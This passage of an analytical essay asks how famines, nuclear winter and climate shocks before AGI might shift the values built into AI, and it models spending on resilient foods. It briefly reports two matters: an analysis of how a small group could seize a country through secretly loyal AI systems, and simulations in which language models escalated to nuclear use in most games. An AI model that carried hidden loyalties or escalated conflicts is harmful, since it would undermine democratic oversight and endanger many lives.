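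The evidence is richest for Sierra Leone, where a civil war from 1991 to 2002 killed more than 50,000 civilians and displaced nearly half the population. Bauer and colleagues describe a study by Bellows and Miguel, who used a survey of more than 10,000 households conducted three to five years after the war. The survey asked whether the war had killed, injured or displaced anyone in the household, and 44% of respondents reported a death. People in affected households were 6.5 percentage points more likely than others to say they attended community meetings, and 2.6 points more likely to say they voted.

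This cooperation may not extend to outsiders. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* describes experiments in Georgia and Sierra Leone in which war made people more willing to share equally with members of their own group but didn't change how they treated anyone else. Research in Burundi found that drought, which resembles famine more than war does, also increased altruism towards people's own group. Bauer and colleagues warn that if war mainly strengthens loyalty within groups, the greater cohesion "need not promote broader peace". They treat this as tentative, because few of the studies define outsiders consistently.

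Studies of Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland are less encouraging. In *Cooperation and conflict*, Silva and Mace (2014) measured donations to schools and a charity, and dropped letters in the street to see who would post them. Conflict made people donate less to the other group's schools and return fewer of its letters, but the study found no evidence that it affected cooperation within a group. *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation* (Silva and Mace, 2015) reported donations from before, during and after riots in Belfast. During the riots people gave less to everyone, including schools of their own religion. Following donations through time makes it easier to tell whether conflict caused the change, but the riots were minor compared with a civil war.

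People can also change in opposite directions during an emergency, which an average would not show. *Patterns of cooperation during collective emergencies in the help-or-escape social dilemma* (2016) reports an experiment in which about 100 people faced a simulated emergency and could give up some of their own chance of success to help others. Nearly all of them had already been classified as either prosocial or individualistic. In the emergency, 52% of the individualists became less cooperative, while 44% of the prosocial participants became more cooperative. The effect of a real disaster might therefore depend heavily on whether prosocial or individualistic people ended up in charge.

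So MacAskill's prediction that people would cooperate less looks doubtful within communities, but there is some support for his prediction that they would be less impartial. Impartiality probably matters more than cooperation for AI, because a country whose citizens trusted one another and feared foreigners could cooperate well on building an AI that served only them.

### Governments after disasters

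Disasters could also either strengthen or weaken democracy. *Storm Autocracies* (Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu, 2022) studied island countries from 1950 to 2020. Large storms can strike most of a small island at once, and nobody controls when they come. The paper compared islands that storms hit with islands that storms missed, while allowing for permanent differences between countries, global events, and each country's long-term trend. In the year after a storm, Polity2, a standard measure of democracy, fell by 4.25%. The paper found no such fall in the average landlocked or coastal country.

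Their explanation is that people who receive prompt relief have less reason to revolt, so a government can restrict political rights more safely. In 1930, less than a month after Rafael Trujillo became president of the Dominican Republic, a hurricane killed 2,000 people in Santo Domingo. Congress suspended constitutional guarantees and gave him the power to do whatever the emergency required. By 1934 he had silenced the opposition or driven it underground. He might have become a dictator anyway, but the hurricane gave him legal powers and a reason to use them that the public supported.

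Researchers at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) have published a larger estimate. They found that repeated natural disasters make democratic backsliding 1.5 times more likely, about the same effect as a populist taking power. They mainly blame emergency measures, which are hard to reverse and can normalize limiting freedoms in a crisis. The effect was strongest in states less able to respond to people's grievances.

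Food shortages may work differently. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Brückner and Ciccone on sub-Saharan Africa, which found that democracy scores rose and transitions to democracy became more common after poor rainfall reduced incomes. One explanation is that people with less to lose are more willing to rebel. If hardship weakens whichever government is in power, it would endanger democracies but might also bring down dictatorships. A global famine could then damage democracy in the United States and weaken one-party rule in China, and the effect on AI's values would depend on which country was ahead in developing AI.

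None of these studies covers a disaster on the scale of a global famine. Storms and droughts usually leave most of the world unharmed and able to send help. In a worldwide food shortage, there might be no one able to help, and governments would have more reason to seize food from one another. The studies make it credible that a large shock would change politics, but they don't establish how much or in which direction.

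### Lasting until AI values are set

A change in what people value takes longer to matter than a change in who governs. In the experiments in Georgia and Sierra Leone, war had a lasting effect on people's preferences only if they lived through it between the ages of about 7 and 20. The people running governments and AI companies when a famine strikes would be well past that age, but someone who was 15 at the time might be running one thirty years later.

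If developers settle the values of advanced AI within a few years of a famine, the famine is more likely to affect those values by changing who holds power. If they take several decades, the values of people who survived the famine when young could matter more. Survivors' values may well last that long, since Bauer and colleagues found that the effects of war did not shrink with time.

After a collapse of civilisation, by contrast, survivors would have to rebuild industry before anyone could build advanced AI. Over a few decades or centuries, people might restore much of what they had lost. In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026) thinks that memories of democracy would still be fairly strong after tens or hundreds of years, at least in places such as Australia and New Zealand. Denkenberger replied that recovery might come too late, because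 the world might fall under a permanent totalitarian government first, or temporarily worse values might shape AGI and become fixed.

### Three routes into AI

A change in society could affect AI through the values developers train into it, the aims of the people who control it, or the laws that govern its use.

AI companies now largely decide for themselves what values to train into their models. OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in its Model Spec, which it revised during 2025, and Anthropic does the same for its Claude models in a constitution it published in January 2026. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's rules above the instructions of businesses and individual users. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not help anyone, including Anthropic, to seize power illegitimately.

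A famine that changed the values of a billion people in poor countries might therefore have no effect on how companies in California train their models, unless it also influenced the companies' staff, investors, customers or governments. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill notes that machine learning researchers can influence AI through their choice of employer, but expects them to lose most of that influence once AI automates their research.

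Public opinion could still matter, because companies don't want their models to cause outrage. MacAskill expects them to prefer models that make predictable moral judgments, stay close to the status quo and avoid political controversy. Public attitudes determine which views are controversial. If a famine made voters in rich countries hostile to refugees, a company might train its models to give foreigners' interests less weight, even if no one there had become more selfish.

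Such a bias would matter less if the AI could later correct it. MacAskill would like AI to be uncertain about ethics and motivated to find out what is good, though he doubts that companies will build it that way. Even if its method of moral reasoning were slightly mistaken, such an AI might correct itself over time, and the influence of a famine on its values might fade. An AI that simply had slightly mistaken values would be more likely to preserve them, so the famine's influence might last forever.

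If AI simply does what its owners want, the values trained into it matter less and who owns it matters more. Forethought's essay cites an analysis by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of how a small group could use AI to take over a country. A leader might have AI systems that were loyal to him personally, someone might build secret loyalties into AI systems, or a few people might have sole access to the most powerful ones. All of this would be easier for a leader who was already ruling by decree because of a food emergency.

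A famine could also change which countries control advanced AI. MacAskill suggests that the United States might offer China a share of the benefits of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) if China lets the United States develop it without a race. He thinks a guaranteed 80% of very large benefits is much better than an 80% chance of all of them. But such a deal requires each side to trust the other to keep its promises, and governments would find that harder if they had recently broken contracts to sell grain while people abroad starved.

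Laws could limit the damage or make it permanent. MacAskill discusses requiring AI to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups. This would stop a leader who tried to seize power illegally, but it would not have stopped Trujillo in 1930, because Congress gave him his emergency powers by law. A famine could also influence laws on matters that have little to do with food, such as what rights AI systems have or who may own resources in space, if it brought a different government to office while legislators were deciding them.

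MacAskill's proposal for temporary laws would help here. Major laws and institutions would expire after, say, 20 years unless legislators renewed them. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a partial precedent. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought these into force four years later. An emergency law with an expiry date would be less likely to outlast the famine that produced it, though a government that had become more authoritarian might renew it.

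Of the three routes, government control seems the easiest for a famine to affect. Governments can gain emergency powers in weeks, and those powers might extend to companies that have so far chosen their models' values with little interference. A broad shift in public morality would take longer to influence the few people who write the rules for AI.

### Whether a rerun of history would be less democratic

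A disaster that changed the values of AI might improve them, but MacAskill expects otherwise because he thinks the world is now more democratic than it would be on average if history were run many times. If so, anything that disrupts today's institutions is more likely to make the world less democratic than more democratic.

History gives this some support. According to *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, for long stretches of recorded history democracies were at best local governments, minor powers or parts of larger autocratic states. Even in ancient Athens, only about 10–20% of residents were citizens.

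But those societies were not industrial. OscarD raises the possibility that democracy might have spread with industry whatever had happened in Athens. The right comparison would then be with other possible industrial societies, but there is only one historical example of industrialisation.

OscarD tried to estimate how easily democracy arises by having Claude, an AI model, list 74 major civilisations and score how democratic each was and how much it owed to earlier democracies. The scores suggested that democracy had about four independent origins: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois, and Tlaxcala in what is now Mexico. He calls this weak evidence, but concludes that if more than a few dozen separate societies survived a collapse, at least one would probably develop some democratic features.

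As a rough calculation, suppose each of 36 isolated societies had a 4-in-74 chance of becoming democratic. The chance that at least one did would be about 86%. But if luck decided which society industrialised first and came to dominate the rest, the chance that it was democratic would be only about 5%. OscarD expects better odds because he thinks democratic and inclusive institutions help economies grow and because survivors would remember democracy. *Democratic resilience* provides some historical support for this, since societies with more political participation have tended to recover better from major catastrophes such as volcanic eruptions.

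People in a world without democracies would be unlikely to wonder how common democracy is across possible histories. Because of this selection effect, the fact that we are asking is also some evidence for MacAskill's view that our history is unusually democratic. OscarD isn't sure that this argument works.

MacAskill's other reason, which he gave in a reply to OscarD in August 2025, is that a nuclear war would do disproportionate damage to the democracies of North America and Europe. OscarD later answered that China and Russia would also suffer badly, and that the places most likely to survive a nuclear winter, when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, are mostly democratic. He named Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa. They are far from the likely targets, and the ocean would keep their coasts warmer.

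His list relies partly on answers from AI models, but he also cites a study that found Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu to be the most resilient countries. The list is a good reply to the claim that democracy would disappear. It is less reassuring about AI if industry elsewhere recovers, because the countries that survive a nuclear winter may not lead the development of AI afterwards. Essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, none of which is on his list.

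The rerun argument is much weaker for a disaster that leaves most institutions standing, because history wouldn't start over. After a 10% loss of crops, for example, most parliaments, courts and AI companies would still be there the next year. The direction of any change in values would depend more on emergency powers and the loss of trust between countries than on how common democracy is across possible histories.

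OscarD considers values separately from democracy, and overall he expects them to be about as good after a collapse as they are now. He finds the case for moral progress strong, although our high opinion of modern values is weak evidence for it, because people in every age tend to think their own values are unusually good, as the Romans probably did. Ruthless people might do better in the first months after a war by looting, but he expects communities that cooperate to do better over several years. Survivors would also inherit some moral beliefs, such as that slavery is wrong.

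### Caution and delay

A disaster might improve the values of AI by making people more careful. Survivors of a nuclear winter, for example, might be slower to accept risks from other powerful technologies. In a note to Forethought's essay, MacAskill accepts that catastrophes can act as warnings but thinks the effect is limited. He points out that the world is not much better prepared for a pandemic now than before COVID-19, while pandemics have become more political and confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen. OscarD agrees that the effect is probably small and adds that countries might instead become more suspicious of each other.

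A famine would also be a warning about food rather than AI, so governments might respond by storing grain without changing how they regulate AI companies. A nuclear war that began as a struggle over AI, the case OscarD starts from, would be a much more relevant warning.

A severe enough disaster might also delay AGI by destroying chip factories or power stations. If political changes caused by the disaster had a 50% chance of disappearing each decade, a ten-year delay would halve the chance that they lasted until developers settled the values of AI. The delay might also give people more time to work out what those values should be. But rival governments that no longer trusted each other might use those ten years to prepare for a race.

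### Whether resilience protects values

If disasters damage values, preventing them protects values, but it is less obvious that preparing to cope with them does. When Denkenberger made his claim about resilience on 7 August 2025, MacAskill replied the same day that he agreed at least about preventing catastrophes, such as nuclear war, but wanted to see the argument for resilience spelled out.

Denkenberger answered with three examples. If a nuclear war destroyed industry without causing a nuclear winter, people could recover sooner by generating electricity with vehicles that run on gas from wood. He expects that in a nuclear winter, countries would by default ban trade and fight over the remaining food, but he thinks they would be more likely to cooperate if they knew that working together could feed everyone. In a severe pandemic, better ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet light could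 slow its spread, and backup supplies of food, water and heating could keep people alive if the power failed. In each case he expects less desperation to lead to better values. He adds that resilience makes civilisation less likely to collapse, which he counts as a benefit because today's values are fairly good compared with what they might have been.

The argument about food depends as much on what governments believe as on what they can grow. Suppose two countries have enough food if they trade, but each will run short if the other stops exporting. A government that expects the other to ban exports has a reason to ban them first. A tested plan for growing food without much sunlight could remove that reason if both governments knew about and trusted it before the crisis. If only one government knew about the plan, it might do much less to keep trade going.

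Evidence on how fighting changes values only partly supports Denkenberger's argument. Wars have often made people more cooperative within their own communities, so a fight over food might not make survivors less kind to their neighbours. His argument is better read as a claim about relations between countries. A famine without export bans or invasions would leave governments with fewer reasons to distrust one another when they negotiated over AI.

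Disaster relief can also strengthen repressive governments. Rahman and colleagues found that disaster aid probably helps pay for political repression after storms. If a resilience programme gave a national government control of the whole food supply, it might save millions of lives but also let the government decide who ate. Local production, or rules that kept distribution independent of the ruling party, would reduce this danger.

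When a catastrophe can be prevented, prevention protects more than resilience does. Food reserves can't restore a democracy after a nuclear war has destroyed its cities, whereas avoiding the war would save both the cities and the harvest. But no one can prevent a large volcanic eruption, so resilience is the only protection against one.

### An invented calculation

Numbers can show how the steps combine, even though no one has measured them. Suppose a shock has a 0.4 chance of changing who holds power or what people value. Such a change has a 0.5 chance of lasting until developers settle the values of AI, and one that lasts has a 0.3 chance of passing into those values. If this happens, the future loses 20% of its value on average. The expected loss from each shock is then

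0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 20% = 1.2%

Because the inputs are multiplied, halving any one of them halves the result. What matters is how wrong each might be. The next table changes one input at a time, using ranges that are also invented:

| Input | Starting value | Range | Loss of long-term potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the shock changes power or values | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6% to 2.4% |
| Chance that the change lasts long enough | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.24% to 2.16% |
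| Chance that it passes into AI values | 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.6 | 0.2% to 2.4% |
| Average loss if it does | 20% | a 10% gain to a 40% loss | a 0.6% gain to a 2.4% loss |

The average loss affects the result most, and it is the only input that can turn the expected loss into a gain, because it combines good and bad outcomes. An average loss of 20% could mean a 75% chance that the future becomes 40% worse and a 25% chance that it becomes 40% better. If the chance of a change for the worse were 60%, the average loss would be 8%, and the expected loss from each shock would fall from 1.2% to 0.48%. At a 50% chance, both losses would be zero. Reducing any of the other three probabilities by a third, the same proportion as going from 75% to 50%, would still leave an expected loss of 0.8%.

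With a loss of 1.2% instead of 5%, the food programme's m would fall from 5 to about 2.

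## Which climate shocks could come before those values are fixed

A famine can worsen the values of advanced AI only if it happens before people settle those values. If they settle them in 2035, a drought in 2070 can't change them, however many people it kills. A shock's effect on the far future through AI values therefore depends more on its chance of happening in the next few years than on the total harm it might do over the century.

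The speed of the shock matters too. A nuclear winter could destroy most of the world's harvest within a year or two, and a volcanic eruption or a season of bad weather could destroy about a tenth of it. If warming cut harvests by 20% over a century, the loss would average only 0.2% a year, and farmers would have time to change what they grow.

### Nuclear winter

Rain washes most smoke out of the lower atmosphere within weeks. Very intense fires, such as those in cities after a nuclear war, might carry soot into the stratosphere, where it could block sunlight for years.

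Researchers at Penn State simulated maize growing at 38,572 locations under six amounts of soot from nuclear war. Mulhollem reports in *Simulating the unthinkable* that 5.5 million tons of soot, from a regional war, reduced the world's maize production by 7%, while 165 million tons, from a global war, reduced it by 80%. Damage to the ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light, which could raise the worst loss to 87%. Planting faster-growing varieties could increase production by 10% compared with no adaptation, but there might not be enough seed. A study described in Rutgers' *Even a nuclear conflict between new nuclear states would decimate crop production* estimated that more than five billion people would starve after a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia.

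Scientists mostly agree that this much soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much soot would get there. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes a split between university scientists, who generally expect severe cooling, and scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, who generally don't. Ross argues that the laboratories benefit from a policy that keeps a nuclear first strike credible. That is a reason to check their work carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

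The laboratories' case rests partly on a simulation by Los Alamos scientists of a war between India and Pakistan. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, they argue that firestorms are unlikely in those countries' dense cities because most buildings are concrete. They accept that their simulation left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud, and that this needs more research. The omission matters because this heat helps smoke rise. We also can't infer much from their result about a war between the United States and Russia, which could involve far more powerful weapons.

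The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, doesn't settle the dispute. Its committee did no modelling of its own, but criticised some older studies for assuming that countries would fire their whole arsenals, when about half is more likely. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, says no US federal agency has set up a research programme on the subject.

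The probability of the war itself is also disputed. The two versions of the model by Denkenberger and colleagues put the chance of a full-scale war between the United States and Russia at about 0.6% and 0.5% a year. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate geopolitical predictions, for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median answers were 5% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters (PR Newswire, *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*), or about 0.24% and 0.05% a year if spread evenly over 21 years. Both of the model's rates are at least twice the experts' and ten times the superforecasters', even though the survey also counted wars between other countries. None of these figures is the probability of a nuclear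 winter, because a war might not put enough soot into the stratosphere to cause one.

### Volcanic eruptions and failed harvests

A large volcanic eruption cools the Earth by sending sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms particles that reflect sunlight. When Tambora erupted in Indonesia in 1815, about 100,000 people died locally and global temperatures fell by about a degree. According to researchers quoted by the University of Birmingham, crops failed in many places, and famine, uprisings and epidemics followed. They cite ice-core evidence that eruptions of this size happen about once every 625 years, twice as often as scientists had thought.

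*Volcanic winters have happened before*, an EA Forum post, estimates a 20% chance per century of volcanic cooling of more than 1°C over land, or about 0.22% a year. Most of the expected harm in its model comes from cooling of 1–4°C, not from the rarest and largest eruptions. Unlike nuclear war, an eruption doesn't become more or less likely as countries compete over AI.

Harvests could also fail if several major farming regions have droughts, floods or heatwaves in the same year. Denkenberger and colleagues cite a British government study that put the chance of extreme weather on several continents at about 1% a year and rising. *Extreme Weather and Resilience of the Global Food System* (2015), by a British and American taskforce, described a plausible worst case in which maize production fell by 10%, soybeans by 11%, and wheat and rice by 7% each. It suggested that a shock expected once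 in 100 years could be expected once in 30 years by 2040.

Losses of this size needn't cause famine if people waste less food and use less grain for animals and biofuel. The danger is that prices rise beyond what the poorest people can pay, or that governments stop exports.

### Ocean circulation and slow warming

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Warming and fresh water from melting ice make the surface water lighter, so less of it sinks. If the circulation shut down, north-western Europe would become much colder and drier. In *Shifts in National Land Use and Food Production in Great Britain after a Climate Tipping Point* (2020), Ritchie, Smith and colleagues estimated that a collapse could reduce arable land from 32% of Britain's area to 7% if farmers did not irrigate. The global loss is harder to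 estimate, because farming in some other regions might suffer less or even improve.

The Atlantic overturning circulation probably wouldn't shut down soon enough to affect AI. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded in 2021, with medium confidence, that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100. In *Continued Atlantic Overturning Circulation Even under Climate Extremes* (2025), Baker, Bell and colleagues tested 34 climate models, and the circulation weakened but did not collapse in any of them. In *Shutdown of Northern Atlantic Overturning after 2100 Following Deep Mixing Collapse in CMIP6 Projections* (2025), Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues examined simulations that ran beyond 2100, and the deep circulation shut down in all those with high emissions and some with lower emissions. People could therefore make a shutdown unavoidable within decades, but most of the damage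 to harvests would come later.

Slow warming is the most certain of these threats and the least sudden. *Impacts of Climate Change on Global Agriculture Accounting for Adaptation* (Hultgren, Carleton and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each additional degree lowers global production by about 120 calories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption. The world is warming by roughly a quarter of a degree per decade. At that rate, further warming would lower production by about 18 calories per person per day by 2032 and 72 by 2050. Total production could still rise if better seeds and farming methods more than offset these losses.

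### How much time there is

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because forecasters define it differently. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median date of October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To count, a single system must pass a long adversarial conversation test, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a model car. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, published in June 2026, the median was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its dates assume AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance.

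The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which is a reason to take the earlier date seriously. Both definitions are also so demanding that people might settle important AI values before any system meets them, since a robot might be able to enforce a dictator's laws without being able to assemble a model car.

If a shock has the same probability *q* every year, the chance of at least one in *T* years is

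1 − (1 − q)ᵀ

Denkenberger put the chance of a 10% food shortfall at 3% a year, while his co-author Anders Sandberg put it at 0.9%. Their "10%" covers any loss between about 3% and 30%, including losses from causes other than climate, such as crop diseases. The table applies the formula to the 6 years from 2026 to 2032 and the 24 years from 2026 to 2050.

| Event | Assumed chance per year | Chance within 6 years | Chance within 24 years |
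|---|---|---|---|
| 10% food shortfall, Denkenberger's rate | 3% | 16.7% | 51.9% |
| 10% food shortfall, Sandberg's rate | 0.9% | 5.3% | 19.5% |
| Extreme weather on several continents | 1% | 5.9% | 21.4% |
| Volcanic cooling of more than 1°C over land | 0.22% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| US–Russia nuclear war, Denkenberger's rate | 0.6% | 3.5% | 13.4% |
| Nuclear catastrophe, experts' rate | 0.24% | 1.5% | 5.7% |
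| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters' rate | 0.05% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

If AGI arrives in 2032, a shortfall before then is unlikely at either rate. If it arrives in 2050, a shortfall before then is slightly more likely than not at Denkenberger's rate, but has about a one-in-five chance at Sandberg's.

The past half century is slight evidence for the lower rate. Denkenberger and colleagues say that it had no disruption as large as those in their 3–30% range. The chance of going fifty years without one is 22% at a rate of 3% a year and 64% at 0.9%. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now think the lower one about three times as likely as the higher. But the past is an imperfect guide if warming is making simultaneous harvest failures more common.

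If AGI arrives later, a shock's effects also have more time to fade. Suppose again that a political change has a 50% chance of disappearing in each decade. If shocks occur at a rate of 3% a year, the expected number whose effects are still present when AGI arrives is about 0.15 in 2032 and 0.35 in 2050. The period is four times as long, but the expected number is only about 2.4 times as large. Even if AGI took centuries to arrive, the number would never exceed about 0.43. Delay therefore makes a shock before AGI much more likely, but increases the expected influence of shocks on AI values by less.

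### What could change the timing

A disaster that delayed AGI would also leave time for another shock. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could make power and water systems fail far from any explosion. Data centres and chip factories need both. If a war delayed AGI by ten years, the chance of another food shortfall during the delay would be 26% at Denkenberger's rate, or 9% at Sandberg's. A drought or a distant eruption would probably cause much less delay, because it would leave most factories and power stations working.

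AI could also make war more likely before anyone builds AGI. Denkenberger and colleagues mention that wars accompanied 12 of 16 past changes in which country was militarily strongest, although they warn against applying this literally today. A government that expected a rival to gain a permanent advantage from AGI might attack first. If this doubled a nuclear-war risk of 0.6% a year, the chance of nuclear war within six years would rise from 3.5% to 7%. The added risk might also be greatest just before people settled AI values, when a war's effects would have little time to fade.

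Military use of AI is another possible source of risk. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. They used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full strategic nuclear war happened three times, always in games with a deadline. These results are a reason not to let such models decide whether to escalate, but they can't show how much the models would raise the yearly risk of war, because real leaders can reject a model's advice and have their own lives to lose.

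The calculation so far assumes that AI values are all fixed at once. But companies might fix some values when they release a powerful system, while governments leave others open for decades. Suppose half of what matters becomes permanent in 2032 and the rest in 2050. At a rate of 3% a year, there would be a 17% chance of a shortfall before the first half is fixed and a 52% chance before the second half is. On average, about 34% of what matters would be exposed to at least one shortfall, compared with 12% at a rate of 0.9% a year. Shocks after 2032 could therefore still have an effect, but only on the half still open.

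Another problem is that resilience projects take time to complete. If a food programme began in 2026 and was ready in 2029, only three years would remain before AGI in 2032. At Denkenberger's rate, the chance of a shortfall in those three years is 9%, about half the chance for the whole period from 2026. If AGI came in 2050 instead, the chance of a shortfall after the programme was ready would be 47%, only slightly below the 52% for the whole period.

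Denkenberger and colleagues also expect resilient foods to lose most of their use once AGI arrives, since AGI would either destroy humanity or provide much better ways to survive a failure of agriculture. If AGI arrived in 2032, a plan that would otherwise be useful for 20 years would be useful for only six. The shorter period would reduce the programme's effects on both extinction risk and AI values. If both effects shrink by the same proportion, the programme's total value falls by 70% but its multiplier, m, stays the same.

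A food reserve could still matter after AGI if governments restricted the use of AI or people shared its benefits unequally. Even if AGI made food shortages easy to solve, its owners might not want to solve them everywhere.

### Warming as an indirect risk

Researchers who take the existential risk from climate change seriously usually worry less about heat killing everyone than about how people would respond to hardship. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues argue that warming could contribute to a global catastrophe through famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease, and could leave societies less able to recover from other disasters. They point out that by 2070, extreme heat could affect two nuclear powers and seven laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. According to Denkenberger and colleagues, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours has estimated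 that extreme climate change would reduce humanity's long-term potential by about 20%.

Others think the indirect risk is small. In *Climate Change and Longtermism* (2022), John Halstead gave a best guess of about one in 100,000 for the indirect risk of existential catastrophe, and struggled to get his estimate above one in 1,000. He expected economic growth and better farming to protect people from much of the damage. He also thought other causes of war between great powers were far more important than climate.

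The evidence on conflict gives each side some support. *Climate as a Risk Factor for Armed Conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019) asked experts how much climate had influenced armed conflict within countries over the past century. The experts' best estimates ranged from 3% to 20% of the risk, and they expected climate's influence to grow with further warming. But they judged poverty, weak states and other causes much more influential. A civil war is also less likely than a war between the United States and China to change who controls advanced AI.

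The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 80,000 Hours figure is the loss if extreme warming happens, whereas Halstead's is the overall probability of a catastrophe. If extreme warming is unlikely, the figures could be closer than they look. Halstead's estimate also leaves out smaller trajectory changes, so someone could accept it and still think warming might make the future slightly worse in a lasting way.

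Even the more worrying climate forecasts matter less for AI values because of their timing. If the worst pressures come in 2070 and people settle AI values by 2050, those pressures will come too late to influence the values, although fear of them might affect politics sooner. Slow warming seems most likely to matter by making sudden shocks more frequent. Suppose the yearly chance of simultaneous harvest failures rises steadily from 1% in 2026 to about 3.3% in 2040, then stays there. Compared with a constant 1% rate, this would raise the chance of at least one such event by 2032 from 6% to 9%, and by 2050 from 21% to 48%. On these assumptions, warming adds much more risk before AGI if AGI arrives in 2050 than if it arrives in 2032.

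## What spending on resilient food is estimated to buy

A food programme can protect the far future only if a shock comes while the programme still works and the shock would otherwise do lasting damage. In their 2022 model, Denkenberger and colleagues quantified both conditions and compared the result with research on AGI safety.

Resilient foods are foods that people could produce at scale with little sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre, protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, and crops in simple tropical greenhouses. The world stores about half a year of food. The paper cites an estimate that if something blocked the sun for five years, about 90% of the people who survived the initial disaster would die. Storing five to ten years of food for everyone would be very expensive, and buying it quickly would leave millions more people malnourished now. The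 proposed programme would instead pay for research, pilots and plans so that people could start producing resilient foods soon after a disaster, but it would not pay for the production itself.

### The steps of the model

For each kind of disaster, the programme's long-run benefit is roughly

B = p × L × a × (1 − h) × T

Here *p* is the chance of the disaster each year, *L* is the loss of long-term potential if it happens, *a* is the share of that loss the programme averts, *h* is a deduction for moral hazard, and *T* is the number of years the programme stays useful. The moral hazard is that a backup food plan might make nuclear war more likely or more destructive. Cost-effectiveness is the total benefit divided by the programme's cost.

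The model covers two disasters: a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and a sudden loss of about 10% of the world's food production. It comes in two versions. Denkenberger chose the inputs for the first, using a survey for the hardest judgements. Sandberg chose all the inputs for the second, which the paper calls the expert version. Both versions draw each input from a range of values 32,000 times, but the averages show how they work:

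| Input (mean) | Survey version | Expert version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of full-scale nuclear war per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a 10% food shortfall per year | 3% | 0.9% |
| Loss of long-term potential from the war | 42% | 7% |
| Loss of long-term potential from the shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of the war's loss averted | 30% | 20% |
| Share of the shortfall's loss averted | 30% | 30% |
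| Moral hazard deduction, war | 4% | 0.4% |
| Moral hazard deduction, shortfall | 2% | 0.04% |
| Years of effect | 20 | 75 |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |

The survey version's probability of war starts from an earlier study of how false alarms could lead either country to launch its missiles. Denkenberger and colleagues lowered that study's estimate because no such war had happened in 47 years. They left out deliberate attacks and wars involving China, so the true risk could be higher. The expert version starts from the 77 years since 1945 without a nuclear war between the two countries. In both versions, the yearly risk falls as years pass without a nuclear war, and the table gives the average over the programme's life.

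Multiplying the survey version's means gives yearly benefits, as shares of the future's potential, of 0.07% for nuclear war and 0.11% for shortfalls, or about 3.7% in total over 20 years. The expert version gives 0.007% a year, nearly all for nuclear war, or about 0.5% over 75 years. The yearly figures are close to the paper's own estimates of the value of being prepared one year sooner, which are 0.2% in the survey version and 0.008% in the expert version.

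At the stated costs, a basis point of future potential would cost about $0.2 million in the survey version and $0.8 million in the expert version. Total existential risk over the next hundred years is 16% in the model, so the survey version implies that spending $80 million could do as much good as removing almost a quarter of that risk.

### Eight answers

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that researches resilient foods, sent the survey to 32 researchers who study global catastrophic risks. Eight replied, four of whom had ties to ALLFED, including two who co-wrote the paper.

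Survey respondents estimated how much each disaster would reduce "the potential of humanity". The survey's list of ways this could happen included extinction, a permanent loss of industry or cities, worse values that made later catastrophes more likely, and worse values in AGI. Respondents gave one percentage for all of these together, which is the accounting method earlier called conversion. That percentage doesn't show how much of the loss comes from lower survival and how much from a worse future for survivors, so the programme's m can't be calculated from it. The survey results already include the trajectory impact.

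Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge several sources of bias. People who volunteer to answer may already favour resilient foods, and people who work on these foods may overestimate both the damage from nuclear war and their own ability to reduce it. The survey's wording is also one-sided, because a question about a "reduction" in potential gives respondents no obvious way to say that a disaster might improve the future.

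With so few answers, one person can change the average a lot. The eight answers for the food shortfall ranged from about 0.03% to 40% and averaged 13%. If only one respondent answered 40%, the other seven averaged about 9%.

### Which disaster does more lasting harm

The two versions disagree about more than the size of the benefit. Multiplying each disaster's yearly chance by the loss it would cause shows where the expected loss comes from:

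| Version | Expected yearly loss from nuclear war | Expected yearly loss from 10% shortfalls | Share from shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.25% | 0.39% | 61% |
| Expert | 0.035% | 0.0003% | 0.8% |
| Survey, with the expert's loss per shortfall | 0.25% | 0.0009% | 0.4% |
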